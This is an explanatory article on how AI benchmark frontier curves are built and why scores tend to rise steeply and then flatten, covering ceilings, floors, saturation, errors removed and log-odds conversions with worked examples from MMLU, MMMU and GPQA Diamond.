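# Why AI benchmark scores rise fast and then slow, and how to judge progress from them

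## What a benchmark curve shows

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines it more briefly as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The tasks, called items, may be exam questions, programming problems, pictures to label or errands to run on a computer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Customers, journalists and governments use those scores to judge how good AI is and how fast it is improving.

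On many benchmarks, though not all, the best score climbs steeply in the first year or two and then flattens. The curve may have this shape because AI advanced quickly and then slowed down, but several other things can produce the same shape. Identifying them requires knowing how the curve is produced.

### From items to a curve

The usual score is the share of items that a model gets right, according to *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. In this invented example, six models take a test of 100 questions, with four options each, over two and a half years.

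| Months after launch | Model | Score (%) | Best score so far (%) | Errors at the best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 31 | 31 | 69 |
| 6 | B | 58 | 58 | 42 |
| 12 | C | 52 | 58 | 42 |
| 18 | D | 84 | 84 | 16 |
| 24 | E | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| 30 | F | 93 | 93 | 7 |

The frontier curve plots the best score so far against time. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) calls it the SOTA curve, for "state of the art". It can never fall, and a model that does not beat the record, like model C, does not appear on it. A flat stretch therefore means only that nobody reported a better score. Researchers may have tried and failed, or they may have lost interest in the test.

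The difference between two percentages comes in percentage points. From model A to model B the record rose by 27 points, from 31% to 58%. (It would also be true to say that the score rose by 87 per cent, since 58 is 1.87 times 31, which is why it matters to know which of the two a headline means.)

The floor is the score that guessing or some other trivial method would get. With four options, blind guessing gets about 25 questions right, so the floor of this test is 25%. Model A's 31% is hardly above that, and about one in ten blind guessers would do as well. On a test with two equally common answers, the floor would be 50%.

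The ceiling, at the other end, is the highest score a model can actually attain. It can be below 100% because tests contain mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong for four of the 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly then loses four marks, so the ceiling is 96%. The six models' developers do not know this, and test makers often do not know their own ceiling either. Ott and colleagues point out that the vast majority of benchmarks have no carefully checked floor or ceiling.

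A benchmark usually has a human baseline between its floor and ceiling, which is the score that a group of people got on the same items. This score depends heavily on who the people were and how much time they had. If specialists averaged 88% here, members of the public might have averaged 40%. Some charts, like Stanford HAI's in its yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), show a model's result as a percentage of the human baseline. Model E's score of 91% would then appear as about 103%, because it beat the specialists' 88%, even though it got nine questions wrong.

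Those nine wrong answers are its error rate, 9%, which is 100% minus the score. Counting errors instead of correct answers can make a curve look quite different. The 27-point jump from A to B removed about two fifths of the errors. The step from E to F was only 2 points and is barely visible on the chart. But if four of model E's nine errors come from the faulty key, a better model could avoid only the other five, and model F avoided two of those, which is also two fifths. Whether the two steps were equally large depends on what the score is meant to measure.

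### A score and the ability behind it

Suppose two people take a ten-question maths test, and one gets 4 right and the other gets 6. We can reasonably conclude that the second person is probably better at maths, allowing for luck on so short a test. Hardly anyone would conclude that the second person is 50 per cent better at maths, although 6 is 50 per cent more than 4.

The ratio of the two scores is worthless because it depends on which questions are on the test. Suppose that both people solved the same four questions out of ten and the second solved two more, so that the scores are 4 and 6. If we add ten easy sums that both can do, the scores become 14 and 16 out of 20, a lead of 14 per cent. If we instead remove three of the four questions that both solved from the original test, the scores become 1 and 3 out of 7, and the second person looks three times as good. The second person scores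 higher on all three tests, but the ratio changes even though neither person's ability has.

An improvement from 4 to 6 correct answers may not represent the same amount of learning as one from 6 to 8, because the next two questions may be much harder or much easier than the last two. A benchmark curve is therefore mainly a good guide to whether a model is getting better or worse, and a less reliable guide to how fast.

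NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Model F beat model E by two questions on the invented test, which establishes that F did better on those 100 questions but is only weak evidence that it would do better on similar ones. If the 100 are a random draw from a large pool, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), so another draw could easily have put E ahead.

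Doing well on similar questions does not establish a broader ability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the larger leap from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability". The second statement is about a property that can't be observed directly, but that should affect results on differently worded questions, in other kinds of task and in real use. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and adding more questions of the same sort does not improve it. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose makers took the questions from a popular tutorial site. The scores are perfectly stable from one run to the next, but the top models are those whose training data included the site, so the benchmark reliably measures memory of particular solutions.

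### Two ways for a curve to be flat

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score too close to its ceiling to be told apart, and it has stagnated when the best score has stopped rising but is still far below the ceiling.

The invented test has reached saturation by month 30. The ceiling is 96%, the record is 93%, and the gap between the two best models is smaller than chance alone would produce. If the record had instead stayed at model B's 58% for two years, that would have been stagnation, and a new kind of model might have made scores rise again. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, but they define stagnation by the top models being statistically indistinguishable rather than by a halt over time. They add that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation in practice, since good estimates of the ceiling and of the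 noise in the scores are rare.

A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when a model reaches the human baseline. Model E passed the specialists at month 24, but with a faultless answer key and ten times the length, the test could have kept separating better models from worse ones for some time after that. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason and because nobody has measured those scores consistently.

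### Why a curve might rise fast and then slow

Four kinds of explanation compete with the obvious one.

One explanation for the plateau is that the scale is bounded. Model E scores 91% and the ceiling is 96%, so the next model can gain at most 5 points, however much better it is. A percentage score must rise more slowly as it nears its limit, even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate or faster. The mathematics of a bounded scale also explains why scores move most in the middle of the range. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about AI from the plateau.

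The curve's shape also depends on how difficult the designers made the test. Designers don't want to publish a test that current models already pass, and a test on which no model will score for ten years isn't much use either, so they have reason to aim a little beyond what current models can do. This is partly why scores start to rise steeply soon after launch. If the questions had been easier, model A might have scored 85% on the first day, and the whole curve would have looked flat. Scores might also have stayed near zero for years if the test had consisted of unsolved research problems.

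The third kind of explanation is that developers aim their work at the test. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), describes a benchmark as "essentially a goal for the AI system to hit". If a score brings prestige, developers will practise for it. Some of that practice builds skills that are useful elsewhere, but some only raises the score, as when test questions get into the training data. Practice tends to raise scores most at the start, when gains are easy, and it declines when developers turn to a newer test. It could therefore explain part of both the fast rise and the slowdown.

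Lastly, the test itself may have faults or limits. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions keep the highest achievable score below 100%, so a curve that flattens at 93% may already have reached its maximum. A test without these faults can still be too narrow. If every question requires the same skill, the score stops rising once models have that skill, and it doesn't reflect anything else they learn afterward.

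All four of these can occur whether or not AI progress has changed speed. A new training method can speed up progress, and progress can slow when a method stops producing gains, all while the scale is compressing the scores and developers are practising for the test. Most curves probably reflect a mixture of these causes, so we can learn little about the speed of progress from their shape alone.

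### The same curve as proof of speed and of a wall

People have drawn large and opposite conclusions from the same benchmark curve. The best-known case is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark appeared in September 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. In *Language models surprised us*, an essay drafted with Kelsey Piper, Ajeya Cotra (2023) used this rise, along with results from a mathematics benchmark and surveys of experts, to argue that most people had severely underestimated the pace of progress, and she expected further surprises.

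In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replotted MMLU scores in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* and extended the curve to OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo. He saw a huge jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another to GPT-4, but little improvement after that. "The wall that I once warned about, in 2022, may finally be approaching," he wrote.

Marcus acknowledged that no model can go from 85 to 115 on a test that ends at 100, that the practical ceiling might be 95%, and that a perfect score might even suggest memorised answers. His "gut sense" was that models had not yet reached the ceiling. To avoid the problem, he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models were still far below good human players. The improvement after GPT-4 was modest there too. This is better evidence than the MMLU plot because a nearby ceiling cannot explain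 it, but it compares only a few models over thirteen months. In April he called the MMLU plot "tentative evidence". In a later post, *CONFIRMED*, he called what he had seen that month "direct empirical evidence".

By early 2025, some people were claiming that AI progress was stalling and others that it was faster than ever. One freelance journalist, who wrote *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint. He changed his mind when a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, made very large gains on hard tests of science and programming. The day after OpenAI announced one such model, o3, he could still find headlines in major newspapers suggesting that progress was slowing.

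His new evidence had the same weakness as the old, but at the opposite end of the curve. The tests that changed his mind were new and still on the steep part of their curves, as MMLU had been in 2022. His conclusion still held up. The *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models improved rapidly through 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, although MMLU scores had little room left to show it.

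## Drawing the curve and describing its shape

To draw a frontier curve, an analyst collects every dated result on a benchmark and keeps only the record scores. If the benchmark counts errors, the analyst first reverses the numbers so that higher always means better. It isn't always clear which scores to reverse. Ott and colleagues took their results from Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark scores. For 87 measures, people had apparently treated high values as better on one benchmark and low values as better on another, so Ott and colleagues had to settle the direction by hand.

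The records are best joined in steps, with a flat line until the next record and then a vertical jump, because a sloping line implies gradual progress that nobody measured. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The best system scored 20% in 2020 and 33% four years later, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024. A straight line from 20% to 75.7% would imply steady improvement over four years, when most of the gain came at the end.

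### How common the pattern is

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly and then fast, the opposite of the pattern people usually describe. Ott and colleagues did the largest study of how often each shape occurs. They gathered 3,765 benchmarks for image and language tasks, with results up to about mid-2022. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had too few to show a shape. They then kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, because a benchmark has a separate curve for each measure it reports.

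To compare shapes, they stretched the curves to a common length and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. They then sorted the curves into three groups using a self-organising map, an algorithm that groups similar items without labelled examples.

| Shape | Curves | Share | An example of the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) |
| Early rise, then a halt | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in video clips) |
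| Halt, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

In this sample, 35% of the curves rose fast and then slowed, while nearly two in three had another shape. The paper's summary that "a large fraction" of benchmarks quickly approached saturation is fair, but a claim that most benchmarks do so would need other evidence.

The 35% figure may be too low. A benchmark that models beat in two or three big jumps never reaches five entries, so the study leaves out the benchmarks that flattened fastest. A curve made only of records also ends at the last record, so if nobody beats that record for four years, the curve doesn't show those flat years. Some of the curves that were still growing in 2022 have presumably flattened since.

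Missing data could push the figure either way. A check of Papers With Code's coverage took 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. Of the 365 citing papers read for the check, 14 reported new records. At that rate, there would be about 291 record-setting papers, and the website had 95, or roughly a third. With only 14 papers to go on, the true share could easily be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If the missing records are late ones, a curve that kept rising will look as if it stopped, and if they are early ones, a steady rise will look like a burst. The algorithm also had to put every curve into one of the groups, however badly it fitted. It seems reasonable to estimate that around a third to a half of well-used benchmarks follow the pattern, but it is hard to be more exact.

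The label also depends on which years one looks at. ImageNet is the paper's example of continuous growth. In her April 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Vanessa Parli used the same benchmark as an example of saturation, because the record had risen by only 0.1 points in 2022. Both descriptions are defensible, since the paper describes the long rise in scores and Parli was describing only its last year.

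### Measuring each step against the whole climb

Benchmarks use many different units, so Ott and colleagues needed a way to compare the size of a step on one with the size of a step on another. They defined the relative improvement, r, of each new record as

r = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

where Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ is the record before it, A is the first result on the benchmark and M is the last. In words, r is the share of all the improvement so far that came from this one step.

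In the previous section's invented test, scores rose from 31% to 93%, a total gain of 62 points. Model B's 27-point step has an r of 27/62, or 44%. The r is 42% for Model D's step, 11% for E's and 3% for F's, so the curve is clearly flattening.

The same calculation gives a different answer at month 18, when model D has just scored 84%. The total gain is then 53 points, of which the step to B accounts for 51% and the step to D for 49%. At month 6, the step to B would account for 100% of the gain, although the record was only 58%.

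The r values of a benchmark always add up to 100%, whether its last record is 40% or 99%. Dividing by the last known result makes an unfinished curve look complete, and every later record shrinks the earlier steps. Rescaling the curves to run from 0 to 1 has the same effect. A curve that stopped at 45% and one that stopped at 99% can look identical afterwards, so the 378 curves in the "halt" group are a mixture of saturated and stagnant benchmarks. (Why a particular curve halted is a separate investigation.)

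Dividing by the distance from the floor to the ceiling would be better, but for most benchmarks nobody has measured either. The formula is still useful for seeing when progress came. For language tasks, the steps were modest before 2018, and several were large in 2018 and 2019. The authors suggest that models improved sharply in those years while scores still had room to rise. For image tasks, they found no simple pattern.

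### Gains from one year to the next

A familiar way to follow progress is to compare each year's best score with the previous year's, as the AI Index does. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the median improvement was 4% over the past year and 42.4% since the benchmarks launched. The year's gain was below 5% on all but seven of the benchmarks. The 2022 edition reported a similar trend.

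These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 52% counts as 4%. The contrast between 4% and 42.4% exaggerates the slowdown, because the first number covers one year and the second covers the whole life of each test. For a five-year-old test, a total gain of 42.4% is about 7% a year. A fall from 7% to 4% is a considerable slowdown, but far less than tenfold. However, the AI Index team left out two well-known reading tests, SQuAD1.1 and SQuAD2.0, because nobody had set a new record on them. Including them could only have lowered the median.

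Two years later, Stanford HAI reported the reverse in its 2025 edition, that AI was mastering new benchmarks faster than ever, citing three tests from 2023. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and charts, the best score rose from 59.4% to 78.2% in a year. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.8% to 87.7%. On SWE-bench, where a model must fix real software bugs, it rose from 4.4% to 71.7%.

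Part of the SWE-bench jump from 4.4% to 71.7% comes from a change in the test. The 4.4% is from the original, larger set of problems, while the 71.7% is from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human annotators had checked and that did not yet exist in 2023. Models certainly improved enormously at this kind of work, but a frontier curve should use the same problems throughout.

The two editions report results from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that progress slowed in 2022 and accelerated in 2024. The 2023 edition mostly covered benchmarks that had been in use for years, while the 2025 headline was about new ones on which scores had plenty of room to rise.

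Scores can rise quickly on some benchmarks and slowly on others in the same year, so a reader's view of that year's progress depends on which benchmark they follow. In Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, the record on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test whose makers rejected questions that existing models could answer, rose by about 30 points in a year, to 38.3%. On OSWorld, which tests models on ordinary computer tasks, the record rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within about 6 points of computer science students who did the same tasks. Meanwhile, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, all scored between 87% and just over 91%.

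Curves can also be nearly flat well below 100%. On TaxEval, a set of tax questions, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 74.5%, and the top model in early 2026 scored 77.1%.

In the overview of the 2026 edition, performance on SWE-bench Verified rises from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. These percentages are shares of the human baseline, according to a note to the accompanying chart, so they don't mean that models could fix nearly every fault in the test. The best raw score in the chapter's chart, which runs to February 2026, is 76.8%.

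A score expressed as a share of the human baseline also changes when the baseline changes. The 2025 edition compared models' MMMU scores with that of a mid-range human expert (82.6%), while the 2026 edition's MMMU chart used the best expert's score (88.6%). The record in February 2026, 88.2%, is 107% of the first baseline and just under 100% of the second.

### Points gained and errors removed

Raw scores can also be compared in two ways, by points gained or by errors removed. MMMU is a good example because the three records from Stanford HAI, including its 2026 edition, are about 13 months apart. At the end of 2023, the best model got 59.4% right and 40.6% wrong. The record rose to 78.2% by January 2025 and 88.2% by February 2026.

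Measured in points, progress nearly halved, from 18.8 points in the first period to 10.0 in the second. Measured as a share of the errors left at the start of each period, progress did not slow. The first gain removed 18.8 of 40.6 points of error, and the second removed 10.0 of the remaining 21.8, both 46%.

The answer changes again if part of the test is faulty. Suppose that 5% of the MMMU questions have wrong keys, so that the ceiling is 95%. The avoidable errors at the start were then 35.6 points instead of 40.6, and the first period removed 53% of them. The second removed 10.0 of the remaining 16.8, or 60%. The same three scores now describe progress that sped up. (The last score comes from a different tester, Vals AI, so a difference of a few points shouldn't carry much weight.)

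The next table does the same sum for MMMU and for other benchmarks in the AI Index, without any allowance for faulty items.

| Benchmark and period | Earlier record (%) | Later record (%) | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, end of 2023 to January 2025 | 59.4 | 78.2 | 18.8 | 46% |
| MMMU, January 2025 to February 2026 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond, 2023 to 2024 | 38.8 | 87.7 | 48.9 | 80% |
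| GPQA Diamond, 2024 to 2025 | 87.7 | 93.0 | 5.3 | 43% |
| ImageNet, 2021 to 2022 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| VoxCeleb, 2021 to 2022 | 99.58 | 99.86 | 0.28 | 67% |

On GPQA Diamond, progress slowed by both measures. The gain in points fell by nine tenths, while the share of errors removed fell by a little under half. The 5.3-point gain still removed 43% of the errors in a year, a fast pace that someone who saw only the points could easily miss.

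The last two rows both come from Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, and both would look flat on a chart from 0 to 100. VoxCeleb tests whether a system can match a voice to a speaker. Its error rate fell by two thirds in a year, from 0.42% to 0.14%. On ImageNet, errors fell by only about one in ninety over the year. Over the previous decade, the best system's accuracy had risen from 63.3% to 91.0%, which means about 13% of the remaining errors were removed in an average year. Progress on ImageNet had slowed sharply, whether measured in percentage points or by the share of errors removed, though some of the remaining errors may have been faults in the labels.

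If models remove a constant share of their remaining errors each year, the curve must flatten. At the MMMU rate of 46% a year, the score would rise by 5.4 points in the year after February 2026 and by 2.9 points the following year.

The share of errors removed can also mislead. It makes early progress look small, since a model that doubles its score from 4% to 8% has removed only about 4% of its errors. Near the top it becomes erratic. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, going from 163 correct answers to 164 removes 100% of the remaining errors. It usually helps to calculate both measures and to be suspicious of a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

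### Choices that change the curve

A frontier curve shows what the best model can do. The median score of each year's new models would be a better guide to what most users get. The top score among many models is also partly due to luck. If ten models, each with a true ability of 90%, take a 100-question test, the top score will be about 4 points too high on average. The record can therefore creep up just because developers submit more models.

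The frontier curve also leaves out improvements below the record, such as a small model matching a score that only larger models had reached before. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stanford HAI reports that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion parameters could do the same. This 142-fold reduction in size matters a great deal to anyone who pays to run a model.

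The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software through which a model takes a test, can affect the score as much as the model does. In Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified in the timeline of model releases, but 71.4% in the chart where every model used the same simple harness. The difference is about as large as the gap between first and tenth place in that chart. Differences between scores mostly reflect the models when the harness is fixed. If the harness changes, the curve also includes progress in the surrounding software, which is real progress for users but makes the curve a less direct measure of the models.

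Spending limits have a similar effect. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 budget and 87.5% with more computing power than that budget allowed. An analyst can justify plotting either score if the other points on the curve were subject to the same limit.

Even the choice of leaderboard can change the curve's shape. GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that may require browsing and reading files. The 2025 edition used GAIA's own leaderboard, where the best system scored 65.1% in 2024. The 2026 edition used a leaderboard at Princeton, where the record was about 20% in January 2025 and 74.5% that September. The Princeton leaderboard evidently did not include the earlier result. It shows a gain of more than 50 points in 2025, but the gain was only about 9 points when measured from the 65.1%. The two series can't be joined into one frontier curve, because the curve would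 drop from 65% to 20% and a record can't fall.

The shape of the curve also depends on how models are dated. OpenAI announced o3 and gave it to safety testers in December 2024, but didn't release it to the public until April 2025. The 2025 edition uses the announcement date, so it counts o3's 87.7% on GPQA Diamond as progress made in 2024. Using the public release date would move part of that year's 48.9-point gain into 2025 and make the curve look less abrupt. The two editions also seem to disagree on SWE-bench Verified. The later one puts the 2024 record at about 60% of the human baseline, although o3's raw score was 71.7%. Since the baseline can't exceed 100%, o3's score must be at least 71.7% of it, so the later figure must come from a different model or harness.

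A benchmark's curve can start before the benchmark was published. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, but its makers tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1, and the AI Index chart starts in 2024. If an analyst plots those scores by test date, they line up vertically at the launch, and the best of them, o1's 8.8%, is the first point on the curve. If the analyst uses the models' release dates instead, the scores form a low, slowly rising line before the steep part. Release dates are better for judging how fast models improve, because a test date depends on when someone ran the test.

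## Converting scores to a scale without a ceiling

Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, whereas counting points makes late progress look small and counting the share of errors removed makes early progress look small. A score's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A model that gets 80% right has four successes for every failure, so its log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of 50% gives 0, and 20% gives −1.39. Log-odds grow without limit as failures become rare, reaching 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

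Between the three MMMU records in the previous section, log-odds rose by 0.90 and then by 0.73. That is a mild slowdown, whereas the gain in percentage points nearly halved and the error rate fell by about the same proportion each time. The argument for preferring log-odds relies on a simple model of how a score depends on ability.

### Steady progress on a bounded test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

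score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The slope, α, is how sharply the score responds to a change in ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the score is 50%.

Taking log-odds undoes the logistic function. If s is the score, then ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), so one extra unit of ability adds α to the log-odds whether the model started at 10% or at 90%. The score itself rises at a rate of α·s(1 − s) per unit of ability, which is greatest at 50%. With α = 1, that rate is 25 percentage points per unit at a score of 50%, 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%.

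Suppose the best model's score rises by one log-odds unit a year on each of two benchmarks, starting at 20% on one and 2% on the other.

| Year | Easier benchmark (%) | Harder benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 65 | 13 |
| 3 | 83 | 29 |
| 4 | 93 | 53 |
| 5 | 97 | 75 |

The models improved at the same steady rate throughout, and the two benchmarks differ only in that the second is 2.5 units harder. Scores on the easier benchmark rise fast at first and plateau by year 5. Scores on the harder one rise slowly for three years and then quickly, which would look like a breakthrough to anyone who followed only that benchmark.

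The units themselves are arbitrary. As Ho and colleagues point out, doubling every α while halving every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. An analyst with one benchmark can therefore compare its log-odds gains in different years, but a gain of one unit on MMMU need not represent as much ability as a gain of one unit on another test. (Ho and colleagues get a common scale by fitting the formula to many benchmarks at once.)

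### Where the S-shape comes from

The S-shape comes largely from differences in difficulty among the items. If a model solves every item below its level of ability and fails every item above it, its score is the share of items easier than that level. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, a few items are very easy, many are middling and a few are very hard. As ability rises, the score therefore climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, following the cumulative normal curve. A suitably scaled logistic curve stays within about one percentage point of this curve everywhere.

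Real models sometimes miss easy items and solve hard ones. This randomness stretches the curve the way a wider spread of difficulty would.

Scores rise faster when a test's items are similar in difficulty. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and the items' difficulties have a standard deviation of half a unit. The score then goes from 2% to 98% in two years. With a standard deviation of two units, the same rise takes eight years, including two years to go from 84% to 98%. A slow final stretch may therefore mean only that the test makers included some items that were much harder than the rest.

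Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the same formula to rate models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores it collects rise more steeply with ECI on some tests than on others. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition, a version of GPT-4o scored 6% and o3-mini, rated about 11 ECI points higher, scored 77%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, two Llama 2 models 18 ECI points apart scored 17% and 70%. In log-odds per ECI point, OTIS Mock AIME is between two and three times as steep. These scores also helped to determine the ECI ratings, so they illustrate the formula but are not an independent test of it. The original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so it was near the top of one curve and near the bottom of the other.

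Item difficulties may not follow a bell curve. If 80 of a test's 100 items are easy and 20 are far harder, the score will rise quickly to about 80% and stay there until models can solve the hard ones. A chart of the scores would flatten even if ability grew steadily, and converting the scores to log-odds would not straighten it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a related problem in which easy items stop separating the best models first, so a growing share of an ageing test provides no information about them.

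Scores rise more sharply on tasks with many steps. If a task has n steps, each with a probability p of success, and failing any step fails the task, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. If a task has ten steps and p matches the scores on the easier benchmark above (40%, 65%, 83%, 93% and 97% in years 1 to 5), the chance of completing it is about 0.01%, 1%, 16%, 49% and 77%. The largest yearly gain is 33 points, compared with 24 for a single step.

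Log-odds correct for this only in part. The log-odds of completing the ten-step task rose by 4.7, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.2 in successive years, which looks like a slowdown even though the log-odds of each step rose by 1 every year. This calculation assumes that a system can't recover from a mistake, and many can. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives a result in which a checker that corrects mistakes along the way limits how far errors build up. The more often a system catches its own errors, the less sharp the rise should be.

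### Converting the GPQA Diamond scores

Real scores need one adjustment before the conversion, because the formula assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. With a floor f and a ceiling c, the procedure is:

1. Rescale the score to (s − f)/(c − f), the fraction of the attainable range that the model has covered.
2. Take the log-odds of that fraction, which works out as ln((s − f)/(c − s)).

GPQA Diamond is a good test case because it has scores with known dates that range from near the floor to near the ceiling. It has 198 science questions with four options each, so the floor is the 25% expected from guessing. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs average 65% and skilled non-experts average 34%, even with web access. Nobody knows the exact ceiling, so the table gives the main records under two assumed ceilings.

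| Date of model | Model | Score (%) | Log-odds, ceiling 100% | Log-odds, ceiling 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 35.7 | −1.79 | −1.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4 | −0.67 | −0.61 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7 | 1.63 | 1.91 |
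| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | 2.11 | 2.57 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45 | 2.74 | 3.82 |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 2.96 | 4.62 |

The first two scores come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* and the next two from its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*. The o1 score is from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the o3 score is from Stanford HAI's 2025 edition. The Gemini 3 Pro score is from Google's *Gemini 3 による知性の新時代*, the Japanese version of *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). The last two scores come from independent tests, one by Vals AI in *GPQA Diamond* and the other by Artificial Analysis.

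The correction for guessing matters most at the start. Without it, the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus would be 0.60 units instead of 1.12. Dividing the gains by the time they took gives these yearly rates:

| Period | Points a year | Log-odds a year, ceiling 100% | Log-odds a year, ceiling 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 14.7 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| March to December 2024 | 49.7 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
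| December 2024 to February 2026 | 6.6 | 0.95 | 1.64 |

Measured in points, scores rose less than half as fast in the last period as in the first. In log-odds, they rose about 15% more slowly if the ceiling is 100% and over 40% faster if the ceiling is 97%. The data are therefore not good evidence that models improved more slowly in 2025 than in 2023, although the raw curve looks much flatter.

However, progress did slow after 2024. That year's record scores included those of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and log-odds rose about three times as fast as in the year before. After 2024, the rate of progress fell by 87% in points, by 69% in log-odds with a ceiling of 100%, and by 51% in log-odds with a ceiling of 97%. The bounded scale explains part of the flattening, and much of the rest is because progress in 2024 was unusually fast.

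Some of these rates depend on the choices described in the previous section. Dating o3 from its public release in April 2025 instead of its announcement changes the last two rates to 2.1 and 1.3 with a ceiling of 100%, and the contrast shrinks by half or more. Starting from Stanford HAI's record for 2023, 38.8% instead of 35.7%, cuts the first year's gain to 0.82 units.

Scores also depend on how the model is prompted and how its answers are sampled. Anthropic reported 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus, averaged over ten runs because scores varied a lot between them. When it put worked examples in the prompt and took the most common of 32 answers, the score rose to 59.5%. That is a difference of 0.51 units, or nearly half a year's progress at the first rate. Deliberate inflation seems a smaller worry. Epoch AI tested eight leading models itself and found no significant difference from the reported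 GPQA Diamond scores, though with standard errors of 2 to 3 points it could have missed a small one.

### How the assumptions change the answer

Vals AI's score of 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview means that the model got nine of the 198 questions wrong. A ceiling of 97% would mean that about six questions have faulty keys, which leaves only three real mistakes. With so few mistakes left, the assumed ceiling largely determines the result. The step from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to GPT-6 Astra is 0.22 units with a ceiling of 100%, 0.42 with 98% and 0.81 with 97%, so lowering the ceiling by one point, from 98% to 97%, nearly doubles the apparent progress. With a ceiling of 96%, GPT-6 Astra's score would be above the maximum and would have no log-odds.

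It is therefore worth calculating the log-odds with several plausible ceilings, as in the table, and discarding any conclusion that depends on which one is used. Checking the remaining wrong answers by hand would narrow the range of ceilings. On some kinds of task the ceiling could be far below 100% even if the answer key has no errors. Majumdar found that top scores were nearly perfect on saturated maths benchmarks but levelled off well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. He attributes the gap to missing context and to questions of taste that have no single right answer.

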